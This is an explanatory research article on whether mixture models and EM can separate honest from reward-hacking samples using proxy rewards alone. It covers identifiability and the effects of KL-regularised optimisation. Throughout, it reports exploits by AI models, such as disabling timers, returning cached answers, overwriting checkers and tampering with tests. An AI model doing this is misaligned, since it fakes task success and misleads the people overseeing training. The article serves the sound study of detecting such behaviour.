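# Can mixture models recover which policy samples are exploiting the reward?

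## What does it mean to split rewards into honest and exploiting samples?

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output for a task, a scoring procedure assigns that output a number, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and each of its outputs is a sample. A training run draws many samples, often several for the same task, and they differ because the policy generates each word partly at random.

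The reward is a number that nearly always stands in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists the usual pairs: user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. The score that training maximises is therefore called the proxy reward, to distinguish it from success at the intended task. Reward hacking happens when an output earns proxy reward through a flaw in the scoring and fails the intended task. Such an output is an exploiting sample. An output that does not exploit the scoring is an honest sample, whether it succeeds or fails at the task.

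A coding task might ask for a function that sorts a list, with tests that compare the function's result to the correct list. An honest solution calls Python's built-in sort. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on tests with known loopholes and showed that a function can instead return a special object that counts as equal to anything it is compared with. This function passes the tests and earns the reward without sorting the list.

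Exploits vary a good deal. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) collects examples from eleven public datasets, including a recommendation letter filled with superlatives because the scoring counts positive words, a program that stores the expected answers instead of computing them, and a program that overwrites its own checker.

The line between honest and exploiting samples is not always sharp. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats reward hacking as a special case of the false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests. An ordinary false positive passes because the tests are incomplete, whereas in a hack the policy looks for a way around them. Rewards alone can't distinguish the two, so both count as exploiting here.

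### Where rewards come from

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between rewards from trained reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges. Work on fast code also uses measured performance as a reward.

A learned reward model is trained on human comparisons, in which people see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers modify a language model to output a single number, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, and train it to give the preferred output the higher number. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that a person prefers output a to output b at 1/(1 + e^−(r_a − r_b)), where r_a and r_b are the two rewards. Because only the difference between rewards matters, adding 5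 to the reward of every output for one prompt would not change how well the model fits the comparisons, so a reward of 3 on one prompt need not mean the same as a reward of 3 on another. This is a problem when pooling rewards across prompts to look for groups.

An automatic verifier compares a final answer with a known one, or runs a test suite, and often returns just pass or fail. A language-model judge is a second model that evaluates the output against written criteria, and its verdict becomes the reward. Ackermann and colleagues give an example of a judge's error, in which a wrong answer in a particular format receives a high reward.

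Rewards based on measured performance have a finer scale. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) rewards kernels, which are small programs for graphics chips, by their speed. A kernel that fails to compile or gives wrong output earns 0. A correct one earns σ(1 + s − 1.8), where s is the speedup over a baseline and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct kernel that matches the baseline earns 0.55, and an honest fourfold speedup earns 0.96.

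*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software and research tasks, describes an exploit by OpenAI's model o3. The model wrote a "kernel" that found the answer the scoring system had already computed, returned it, and disabled the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. On a raw speed scale, that sample would be very far from any honest one. But under the formula of Tehrani and colleagues, it would have earned at most 1 if it had passed their checks, only slightly more than the honest 0.96.

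### The mixture and the membership probability

Training already computes proxy rewards, but an audit, meaning a trusted check of whether a sample did the intended task, takes a lot of extra work. Sorting the samples by reward alone is therefore attractive. The natural tool is a mixture model, which describes a population as a blend of subpopulations when nobody recorded which members belong to which subpopulation.

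Write g for the distribution of rewards among honest samples, h for the distribution among exploiting samples, and w for the exploiting share, the fraction of all samples that are exploiting. The distribution of all rewards together is then

f(r) = (1 − w)g(r) + wh(r).

The mixture has two components, g and h. Each is a density, a curve whose height at r shows how common rewards near r are in that group. In the simplest example, g is N(0,1), a normal bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and h is N(d,1), the same curve shifted toward higher rewards by a separation of d. Hacks can make up a large share of the samples, and in experiments by Beigi and colleagues they rose to about 65% by late in training.

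Once w, g and h are known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a sample with reward r came from the exploiting component. This is its membership probability:

wh(r)/f(r).

The formula is easiest to follow with counts. Suppose d = 2 and w = 0.05, so that 1,000 samples contain 950 honest and 50 exploiting ones. Between rewards of 1.95 and 2.05, we expect about 5.1 honest samples, from the upper tail of the larger group, and about 2.0 exploiting samples, from the peak of the smaller one. The membership probability is therefore 2.0/7.1, or 0.28. Even a sample at the centre of the exploiting group is more likely to be honest, because honest samples are so much more common.

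### One iteration of EM

In practice, w, g and h are unknown and must be estimated. If we knew which samples were exploiting, we could compute the share and the two means as plain averages, but calculating the memberships with the formula above requires the share and the means. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between estimating the memberships and estimating the share and means. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) gave the method its name and general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, and noted that others had invented special cases of it many times before.

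This example uses eight invented rewards: −1.0, −0.5, 0.0, 0.5, 1.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.5. We assume two normal components, each with standard deviation 1, and guess an honest mean of 0, an exploiting mean of 2 and an exploiting share of 0.5.

The expectation step computes each sample's membership probability under the guess. For the reward of 2.0, the exploiting curve has height 0.399 and the honest curve 0.054, so the probability that the sample is exploiting is 0.5 × 0.399 divided by (0.5 × 0.054 + 0.5 × 0.399), which is 0.88. The same formula gives the probabilities for the other seven samples.

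| Reward | Probability exploiting | Probability honest |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −0.5 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.0 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3.5 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Total | 3.78 | 4.22 |

The maximisation step treats these fractions as counts. The new exploiting share is 3.78/8 = 0.47. The new exploiting mean is the average of all eight rewards, each weighted by its probability of being exploiting, which gives 8.21/3.78 = 2.17. The honest mean, weighted by the probabilities of being honest, is −0.21/4.22 = −0.05.

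That completes one iteration. The next starts from the new values, and the sample at 1.0 drops from 0.50 to 0.44. The process repeats until the values stop changing.

Statisticians measure fit by the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the observed data. Dempster and colleagues proved that an EM pass never lowers the likelihood, and here the first pass raises its logarithm from −14.01 to −13.90. EM can still miss the best overall fit by settling on a local peak that depends on the starting guess, so analysts usually run it from several starts. Fixing the standard deviation also prevents a meaningless solution in which one component shrinks onto a single data point and drives the likelihood up without limit.

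### Four tasks that look like one

"Finding the reward hackers with a mixture model" can mean four things. The first is detection, which tests whether w, the share of exploiting samples, is above zero. The second is estimating w. The third is estimating the two distributions g and h, which tells an analyst the reward that exploitation typically gets. The fourth is recovery, which identifies the individual samples that exploited. Once those samples are known, the other three can be worked out by counting. People tend to reason in the opposite direction, from detection to recovery, but each step then needs information that the previous one did not supply.

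You can detect a second group of samples without knowing how large it is. Suppose honest rewards follow N(0,1) and 2 of 10,000 samples have a reward of 9. Honest samples will not produce those rewards by chance, so some other group exists. The two outliers are consistent with that group making up 0.02% of the samples, but also with it making up 5% if most of its members have ordinary rewards.

Knowing the share w of exploiting samples does not determine the two groups' reward distributions, g and h. If honest samples average 0, exploiting samples average 2, and the whole batch averages 0.3, then w must be 0.15, but g and h could still have many different shapes. Even knowing both w and the batch's reward distribution f exactly is not enough. With w = 0.5, both groups could be distributed exactly like f, or one could hold every reward below the median and the other every reward above it. The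 split is unique only under extra conditions on g and h.

Knowing the reward distributions is also not enough to identify which samples are exploiting. In the EM example, the starting guess gives the sample at 1.0 a membership probability of exactly one half. If that guess were exactly right, a million more rewards from other samples would not change this probability, because they would add no information about this sample. Similarly, the column totals give 3.78 exploiting samples among the eight, but the model assigns no sample with certainty. The reward cannot help at all when correct answers and hacks receive the same reward, as they do in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), where the verifier checks only the last two digits of a twelve-digit answer.

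METR's search for reward hacks is a small example of the gap between detection and recovery. METR looked for hacks by flagging runs with anomalously high scores, and compared this with having a language model read the transcripts. On one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), the two methods together found five real hacks, three of which the high-score search had found. Three hacks are enough to show that hacking occurred, but recovery also requires identifying the hacks that the search missed. Some of those misses may have been failed attempts, which METR counted as hacks but the definition used here would not. Both methods produced so many false positives that METR used them only to choose which runs to review by hand.

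### The groups come without names

The EM example called one component "exploiting" from the start, but the label did not affect the arithmetic. If the exploiting mean instead starts at 0 and the honest mean at 2, the algorithm goes through the same steps, and after one pass it gives an exploiting share of 0.53 and an exploiting mean of −0.05. The log-likelihood is still −13.90, so both labellings fit the eight rewards equally well. A mixture model returns two unnamed groups, and calling one of them "exploiting" is an assumption that has to come from outside the fit.

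The usual assumption that exploits score higher is reasonable but can mislead. A policy has little reason to learn an exploit that earns less reward than honest work, and METR relied on the assumption in its search. The Qwen Team reviewed a coding model's behaviour in training runs where about 60% of attempts passed the tests. Attempts that looked up a ready-made solution passed 72% of the time, but those that tampered with the evaluation machinery passed only 41% of the time. These behaviours are suspicious rather than confirmed exploits, and the model may have tampered mostly on tasks it was already failing. Even so, looking only at the higher rewards would have missed most of the tampering.

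The two groups may also have nothing to do with exploitation, which is probably a bigger worry. Rewards can split simply because some honest samples succeed and others fail. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) gives a kernel 0.4 for compiling, a further 1.0 for correct output and up to 1.5 more for speed. Honest kernels therefore cluster at 0, at 0.4 and from 1.4 upwards, and a two-component fit could easily separate working code from failing code instead of honest code from exploits.

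Beigi and colleagues scored each solution twice, once with the proxy tests and once with a complete test suite that was not used in training. They classed a solution with a proxy score of at least 0.8 as a hack if it scored below 0.1 on the complete suite, "robust-honest" if it scored at least 0.8, and "narrow-honest" if it scored in between. All three kinds have high proxy scores, so a mixture component of high rewards would contain all of them.

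The samples may not form two groups at all. *Finite Mixture Models* (McLachlan, Lee and Rathnayake, 2019) describes the search for group structure as only one use of these models. *Finite mixture models and model-based clustering* (Melnykov and Maitra, 2010) mentions another, loosening assumptions about the shape of a distribution. Two normal curves added together can describe a single skewed population reasonably well, so a good two-component fit is weak evidence that two kinds of sample exist.

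Someone has to look at the samples to label the groups as honest or exploiting. *Model-based Clustering* (2018) observes that experts often cannot specify beforehand what grouping they want, and can judge one only when they see it. In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) clustered samples into two groups, using features of the model's internal computation instead of rewards, and noted that the groups had no meaning at first. They then took the 16 samples nearest each group's centre, had strong language models, acting as an expert, mark each one as hacking or not, and used those marks to label the whole group.

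An analyst can name the groups by inspecting only thirty-two samples. But membership is least in doubt for samples near the centre of a group, so inspecting them tells the analyst little about a sample like the one at 1.0.

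## What do the rewards of a trained policy look like, and how does training change them?

The running example assumes two normal curves of equal width, with the exploiting one shifted toward higher rewards. Real rewards rarely fit this assumption. Exploiting samples can score far above non-exploiting ones or about the same, and rewards can form two groups even in a policy that has never been trained to maximize them. Training also changes the distribution as it runs.

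### Two peaks before reinforcement learning

In *Sample, Don't Search*, Faria and Smith (2025) studied ways of choosing among many sampled answers. Their policy had learned from example answers but not through reinforcement learning. They sampled 1,024 responses to each of nine grade-school maths problems, scored them with a reward model, and fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to each problem's rewards. The rewards formed two peaks with different means and spreads. Faria and Smith report the same pattern for all three reward models they used.

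Faria and Smith suspect that the two peaks come from training on comparisons, which pushes preferred answers above rejected ones and may sort responses into two clusters. They attribute each cluster's normal shape to the central limit theorem, since a reward is the sum of a huge number of values inside a neural network. This second explanation is weak, because the theorem needs terms that are not strongly dependent, and those values depend heavily on one another. The first is plausible, but the two peaks could also be right and wrong answers. Faria and Smith do not report which responses in each peak were correct, so we cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

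Nothing suggests that the upper peak consists of exploits, but some answers near the top of it are wrong. Faria and Smith also tried picking the highest-reward response out of 1,024. On a set of harder maths problems, that response was right 31.6% of the time, while the most common answer among the 1,024, which is chosen without using the reward, was right 49.4% of the time. On the grade-school problems the figures were 74.3% and 86.3%. The wrong answers that had the highest reward count as exploiting samples under the definition used here, even though the policy had not been trained to produce them. A two-component fit would probably group them with the correct answers.

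### A fixed bonus for a known flaw

In most training runs nobody knows exactly what the flaw in the reward is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding the flaw themselves. In their environment, CHERRL, one language-model judge gives each response a clean score. A second judge looks for one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain favoured words. The policy trains on

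proxy reward = clean score + 0.5b,

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it does not.

This reward is a mixture by construction. Let p be the share of responses with the feature, c₀ the density of clean scores among responses without it, and c₁ the density among responses with it. The proxy rewards then follow

f(r) = (1 − p)c₀(r) + p c₁(r − 0.5).

If the feature were unrelated to quality, c₀ and c₁ would be identical, and the second component would be a copy of the first shifted 0.5 to the right. The distance d is this shift divided by the standard deviation of the clean scores, so a standard deviation of 0.25 would give d = 2, as in the running example, and one of 0.5 would give d = 1.

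When the feature is correlated with answer quality, the gap between the two mean rewards is 0.5 + (m₁ − m₀), where m₁ and m₀ are the mean clean scores of responses with and without the feature. If responses with the feature are worse on average, their lower clean scores cancel part of the 0.5 bonus.

Wang and colleagues measured this association over the first 60 training steps, before any hacking began. They counted a response as successful if its clean score was above 0.5, then computed an odds ratio. This is the odds that a successful response has the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio below 1 means the feature is more common among unsuccessful responses.

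An odds ratio does not determine the gap in mean scores, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 each score is on. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the gap, assuming that every clean score is either 0 or 1 and that half of the responses without the feature succeed.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began | Illustrative gap in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
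| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 0.35 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 0.36 |
| Instruction following | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 0.46 |
| Health questions | Favoured words | 0.91 | 91 | 0.48 |
| Health questions | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 0.50 |
| Instruction following | Favoured words | 1.09 | 116 | 0.52 |

An odds ratio of 0.53 means that about 35% of the self-praising responses succeed, compared with 50% of the others. Their mean clean score is therefore 0.15 lower, which cancels part of the reward gap between the two groups and reduces it from 0.5 to 0.35. Most of the other features show almost no cancellation. The cancellation could grow later in training, because the clean score levelled off or fell once hacking took hold, while the proxy reward kept rising.

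The shifted component can include samples that do not exploit the reward. A response that praises itself and also answers the question well collects the bonus without failing the task, so it is not an exploiting sample. In the illustration, more than a third of the self-praising responses are good answers. Even a perfect split of the two components would only identify the responses that praise themselves, and someone would still have to find the failures among them.

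### Speedups that look impossible

Exploits stand out most when the reward is a measured speed. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write GPU kernels. Early versions of one kernel showed speedups of more than 1,000 times over the reference code because they returned stored results instead of repeating the computation. After Luo and colleagues wrote rules against this, the best genuine kernel for the same task reached a speedup of 92.68 times, so the exploits could be identified without a mixture model.

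A kernel can beat a calculated hardware limit without exploiting the reward. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models write 30 kernels each and compared the results with a bound calculated from the chip's peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. They accepted 103 kernels that beat the bound while keeping the original algorithm. Some used lower-precision arithmetic and still met the accuracy requirement, while others kept data on the chip between steps. The bound assumed standard precision and repeated trips to memory, so it applied to only one way of doing the computation. Another 15 kernels beat the bound by changing the algorithm, and one reached 201 times the bound.

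In an earlier round, Zhang and colleagues had found that models exploited unrepresentative test inputs on two tasks. These exploits reached 24 to 78 times the bound on one task and up to 54 times on the other. The most extreme honest kernel exceeded the bound by a larger factor than any of them, although it was for a different task.

Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, use a similar bound more cautiously, as a reason to inspect a submission. They also ran checks during execution on every submission from their own coding agents and had a language model review the code. This flagged 589 submissions (14.5%). The most common reason was lower-precision arithmetic (259 submissions), and 134 had interfered with the timing functions.

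Lower precision can be either an exploit or an acceptable optimization. It was the most common exploit in Lin and colleagues' study, but 66 of the kernels that Zhang and colleagues accepted relied on it. Whether it is an exploit depends on how much accuracy the task requires, which a speed measurement doesn't show. Lower-precision code does run faster, often by an amount that would not look suspicious.

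Some exploits earn an ordinary reward. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. Kernel* that a policy can copy the reference code, which passes the correctness tests and runs at about 1.0 times the reference speed. Their reward is 1 for a correct result plus the speedup, which is capped at 3, so a copy earns 2 out of a possible 4. An honest kernel that only matches the reference speed also earns 2. What they call lazy optimisation, where the policy writes a genuine kernel for a trivial part of the computation and leaves the slow parts alone, earns roughly 2 as well. Because of the cap, an honest fourfold speedup and a fake thousandfold one both earn 4.

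Liu and colleagues record which kernels launch to catch another exploit, code that contains a custom kernel but never runs it. They found hacks in about 10% of the code that an earlier model, AutoTriton, wrote for one set of benchmark tasks. Both this figure and the 14.5% include only the hacks that the checks could detect. The agents in the other three kernel studies also searched for fast code without any updates to the underlying model. Their results are good evidence of the rewards that exploits earn, but not of how common exploits would become with training.

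### Peaks that come from pooling prompts

Fitting one mixture to a whole training batch can produce two groups just because the prompts differ. For example, if rewards average 0 on hard prompts and 4 on easy ones, each with a standard deviation of 1, an equal mix of the two has two clear peaks even when no sample exploits the reward.

Besides the kernel with a genuine speedup of 92.68 times over the reference, Luo and colleagues produced one for a different task with a genuine speedup of 1,101 times, ranging from 107 to 5,366 times depending on the input. If an analyst pooled the two tasks, the fake speedups above 1,000 times on the first would fall among the genuine speedups on the second.

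Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, did pool scores across prompts, although the scores measured a model's confidence in its reasoning, not reward. They found two peaks in the combined scores from each benchmark, fitted two normal components, and used the membership probabilities to decide when a larger model should take over. Confidence tended to be higher when the reasoning was correct, which probably explains part of the split. A mix of easy and hard questions could produce the same shape, and the fit alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

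Pooling can also hide exploitation inside a peak. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. As a stress test, they gave a reward of +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The two rewards are clearly separated, but the +5 group contains both correct refusals of risky questions and useless refusals of harmless ones, and only the prompt distinguishes them.

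The usual way to correct for differences between prompts is to subtract each prompt's average reward, but this can also remove much of the difference between exploiting and honest samples. Suppose d = 2, and the policy exploits on 90% of its samples for prompt A but only 10% for prompt B. The average rewards are 1.8 and 0.2. After subtraction, exploiting samples on prompt A centre on 0.2 and honest samples on prompt B centre on −0.2, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 standard deviations to 0.4.

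Fitting a separate mixture to each prompt avoids this problem but needs many samples. If 1% of responses were exploits, the 1,024 responses that Faria and Smith drew for each problem would contain about ten exploits. With only 16 samples per prompt, a given prompt would have no exploits about 85% of the time.

### When every sample exploits a little

So far we have assumed that a sample either exploits the reward or does not. This is reasonable when a program disables a timer, but much less so when a judge slightly prefers long or flattering answers, because nearly every answer is long or flattering to some degree.

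Suppose the proxy reward is r = q + b, where q is the quality of the answer and b is the extra reward from the judge's bias. Let q and b be independent and normal, with mean 0 and variances of 0.8 and 0.2. Then r follows N(0,1). If training raises the average of b from 0 to 1, the whole distribution moves one unit to the right and keeps its shape. The policy now gets an average of one unit of undeserved reward per answer, but there is no second group, so the exploiting share w has no meaning. A two-component fit with EM would still return two groups, but the boundary between them would be arbitrary.

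Even in CHERRL, where the bonus is all-or-nothing, the resulting behaviour varied by degree. Five of the researchers read 120 responses and labelled the rewarded feature in each as absent, weak or dominant. All five agreed on 85 responses, and on 34 of the other 35 they disagreed only between neighbouring labels. They could apply the scale consistently, but they needed its middle category, which a two-group model lacks.

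The features also took hold at different speeds. Wang and colleagues used twelve pairs of thresholds to estimate when hacking began. The twelve estimates fell within 4 steps of one another for favoured words in health answers, but spread over 142 steps for the format feature. A sample of rewards taken during those 142 steps would include many from responses that only partly showed the pattern.

### How optimisation reweights a mixture

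Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further in pursuit of reward.

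The policy that maximises this quantity multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/β), where r is the output's reward, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The distribution of rewards therefore changes from f(r) to a distribution proportional to e^(r/β)f(r).

Faria and Smith worked out what this does to a mixture of two normal curves. Take one component with mean μ and variance σ². Multiplying it by e^(r/β) adds r/β to its exponent, and completing the square gives

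r/β − (r − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(r − μ − σ²/β)²/(2σ²) + μ/β + σ²/(2β²).

The first term on the right is a normal curve with the same variance and a mean that is higher by σ²/β. The other two terms do not involve r, so they only scale the component, by a factor of

C = exp(μ/β + σ²/(2β²)).

The result is still a mixture of two normal distributions. Each one shifts to the right, and its weight is multiplied by its own C. The weights are then rescaled to sum to 1.

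In the running example both variances are 1, so both means rise by 1/β and the separation d stays the same. The variance part of C is also the same for both groups and cancels. What remains is a rule for the odds that a sample is exploiting:

new odds = e^(d/β) × old odds.

Starting from d = 2 and an exploiting share of 1%, this gives the following.

| β | Honest mean | Exploiting mean | Separation | Exploiting share |
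|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 97% |

During training, exploiting samples go from rare to nearly all of the policy's samples, but their rewards don't move further from those of honest samples. Separating the two groups gets easier at first, because the mixture model has more exploiting samples to fit, then harder as honest samples become rare.

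Training does not change the membership probability at any given reward, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator of wh(r)/f(r) by the same e^(r/β). In this example, a sample with a reward of 3.3 has a 50% chance of being an exploit before training and at every value of β. Training does change the share of samples that score above 3.3, from about 0.15% before training to about 99% at β = 0.25. So in principle, an analyst could work out the membership probabilities from an early checkpoint and keep using them.

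In practice that would be risky. At β = 0.25, the average honest reward is 4, which only about 1 in 30,000 honest samples reached before training. A few thousand early samples can't show whether the curve is still normal that far out. Faria and Smith also derive a rough equivalence between β and picking the highest-reward output from a number of samples. For a single normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, β = 0.5 corresponds to picking the best of about 40 samples, and β = 0.25 to the best of about 30,000.

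The formula also describes the ideal policy, and real training may stop well short of it. In CHERRL, Wang and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses in every case, although under the formula a larger bonus should have made the exploiting share grow much more. The bottleneck seems to have been the model's ability to write in that format, since it did so only 66% of the time when asked directly, against 95% or more for the other features. In two of their eight combinations of task and feature, the policy never started exploiting the bonus. They suspect the behaviour was too rare to begin with, which fits the formula, since a share of zero stays at zero.

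Yao and colleagues found results in the same general direction. They compared each trained model's responses with those of the model it started from. In several settings, hacking was more common among responses whose reward had gone up than among all responses.

### When one group has the wider spread

The separation stays fixed only because the two variances in the example are equal. If they differ, the logarithm of the odds changes by

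(μ_h − μ_g)/β + (σ_h² − σ_g²)/(2β²),

where h marks the exploiting group and g the honest one. As β shrinks, the second term grows faster than the first, so the group with the larger variance eventually wins, whatever the means. Strong optimisation selects from the far upper tail, and far enough out the wider curve is always the higher one.

An exploit might earn about the same reward every time. In this example, it starts at 1% of samples with a mean of 2, as before, but with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its share rises to about 13% near β = 0.375, then falls to 7% at β = 0.25 and 0.04% at β = 0.15. The honest group also comes to have the higher mean, 4 against the exploiting group's 3 at β = 0.25, so an analyst who labelled the higher group as exploiting would mislabel both groups.

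The opposite case is an exploit that earns no more than honest work on average but whose rewards vary more, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Its share rises from 1% to 11% at β = 0.5 and to more than 99% at β = 0.25. Average rewards before training would not have revealed this risk.

Both cases depend on rewards having no upper limit. When rewards have a maximum, as with a test suite or a capped speedup, strong optimisation concentrates the samples there and the variances no longer matter.

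Normal curves have thin tails, so very high rewards are extremely rare and a policy that pursues them incurs a large KL penalty. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that if the errors in a reward have a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are rare but not vanishingly so, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and without improving at the task.

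A short calculation shows why. Suppose the policy behaves as it did before training, except that with probability ε it picks an output whose reward is above some high level t. The KL divergence is then at most ε × ln(1/P(r > t)), where P(r > t) is the chance of such an output before training. If that chance is 1/t³, then with t = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001, the average reward rises by about 1,500 while the KL divergence is at most about 0.04. If the original rewards followed a normal distribution, the divergence would grow with the square of t and the average reward only in proportion to t, so beyond some t the added divergence would outweigh the added reward.

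Although the exploits in this case make up just 0.1% of the samples, their rewards are so extreme that a simple threshold would find them. Kwa and colleagues found that the tails of several learned reward models were consistent with thin tails, so this problem may be more likely with raw speed measurements. Liu and colleagues capped their speedup reward partly to stop rare timing errors from producing enormous rewards. The cap is sensible for training, but it also removes outliers that would have revealed some exploits, unless someone records the uncapped speeds.

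### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have fitted a mixture to the rewards of a policy known to be exploiting and checked, sample by sample, which exploits the fit found. Faria and Smith fitted mixtures to rewards but had no exploit labels. Lee and colleagues used membership probabilities to make decisions, but their mixtures were fitted to confidence scores rather than rewards.

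CHERRL could supply the missing labels, because it records the clean score and the bonus separately for every response. A researcher could hide both, fit a mixture to the proxy rewards at successive training steps, and compare the membership probabilities with the hidden values. They would need a rule for classifying responses that earn the bonus and also do the task well. The results would probably differ between a feature that appears within 4 steps and one that takes 142.

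## When does a reward distribution have only one possible split?

A mixture model is identifiable when only one combination of exploiting share w, honest density g and exploiting density h gives the overall reward density f. Without assumptions about g and h, the model is not identifiable. Different splits can then produce exactly the same distribution of rewards, and no amount of reward data can show which one is right. Checking a fit against hidden labels would show whether it found the right groups in that case.

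### Any distribution can be cut anywhere

Suppose 100 samples earn whole-number rewards from 1 to 5. The last three columns of the table show three guesses about how many samples at each reward are exploiting.

| Reward | All samples | Guess: only the top reward | Guess: everything above 3 | Guess: one in five at every reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
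| 4 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 30 | 20 |

Every guess fits the rewards perfectly, because the remaining samples at each reward count as honest. The exploiting share is 10%, 30% or 20% depending on the guess.

A continuous reward distribution f can be split the same way. Pick any threshold, let w be the fraction of rewards above it, and let h and g be the distributions of the rewards above and below it. Then (1 − w)g + wh equals f. Aragam, Dan and colleagues (2018), in *Identifiability of Nonparametric Mixture Models and Bayes Optimal Clustering*, point out that this works for any partition into any number of pieces, so knowing the number of groups does not make the split unique.

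We don't need a threshold either. Take any function m(r) between 0 and 1, call it the membership probability, and set

w = ∫ m(r)f(r) dr,  h = mf/w,  g = (1 − m)f/(1 − w).

These also combine to give f. So without assumptions, the rewards do not rule out any membership probability for any sample.

Ruling out sharp cuts by requiring smooth groups with thin tails does not guarantee a single split. Aragam and colleagues show this with a mixture of three normal curves. To adapt their example to rewards, suppose honest failures centre on 0, honest successes on 4 and exploits on 8, and that they make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the samples. An analyst who knows only that there are two groups has to combine two of the three curves, and all three pairings give smooth, thin-tailed groups. If the exploiting group contains the curve at 8, its share could be 20%, 50% or 70%, depending on the pairing.

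Aragam and colleagues restore uniqueness by assuming, roughly, that the pieces of each group lie closer to one another than to the pieces of the other group. Rewards can easily violate this assumption. If the exploits centred on 5 instead of 8, honest successes would be much closer to the exploits than to the honest failures.

### Components from a known family

The usual solution is to assume that both components come from a particular family of distributions. Teicher (1963) proved in *Identifiability of Finite Mixtures* that this works for normal distributions. If g and h are different normal distributions, f determines their means, their variances and the share w, but not which group is the exploiting one.

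Yakowitz (1969), in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*, gives the general condition, which he had proved earlier with Spragins. Mixtures from a family are identifiable exactly when the family is linearly independent, meaning that a weighted sum of different members is zero everywhere only if all the weights are zero. If two different splits gave the same f, subtracting one from the other would leave a sum that is zero everywhere but whose weights are not all zero.

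Normal curves pass because of how their tails behave. Suppose some weighted sum of different normal curves is zero everywhere. Far enough to the right, the curve with the largest variance (or, if several tie, the one among them with the largest mean) is vastly taller than all the others, so they cannot cancel it and its weight must be zero. The same argument then applies to the remaining curves in turn, so every weight must be zero. In the running example with d = 2, h/g equals e^(2r − 2), which is about 7 at a reward of 2, about 3,000 at 5 and about 66 million at 10.

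The proof assumes that f is known exactly, but a real batch of rewards gives only an approximation of it. Many pairs of non-normal groups could produce nearly the same f, so the uniqueness depends on assuming that the groups are normal at least as much as on the data.

Yakowitz lists several other families whose mixtures have only one possible split, including the Poisson, gamma and Cauchy distributions. Mixtures of uniform distributions can have more than one. For example, rewards spread evenly between 0 and 2 could be an equal mix of one group spread evenly over 0 to 1 and another over 1 to 2, or they could be 25% from a group spread evenly over 0 to 0.5 and 75% from a group spread evenly over 0.5 to 2.

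Mixtures of binomial distributions can also have more than one possible split, which matters for coding tasks. A binomial distribution describes the number of passes in a fixed number of independent tests with the same chance of passing. With one test per task, a pass rate of 40% could mean that 40% of samples exploit and honest ones never pass, or that 20% exploit and honest ones pass a quarter of the time. With two tests, there are two independent frequencies but three unknowns: the share of samples that exploit and the two pass rates. Using more tests gives more equations, but tests of the same program rarely pass or fail independently. For example, a program that overwrites its checker passes all of them.

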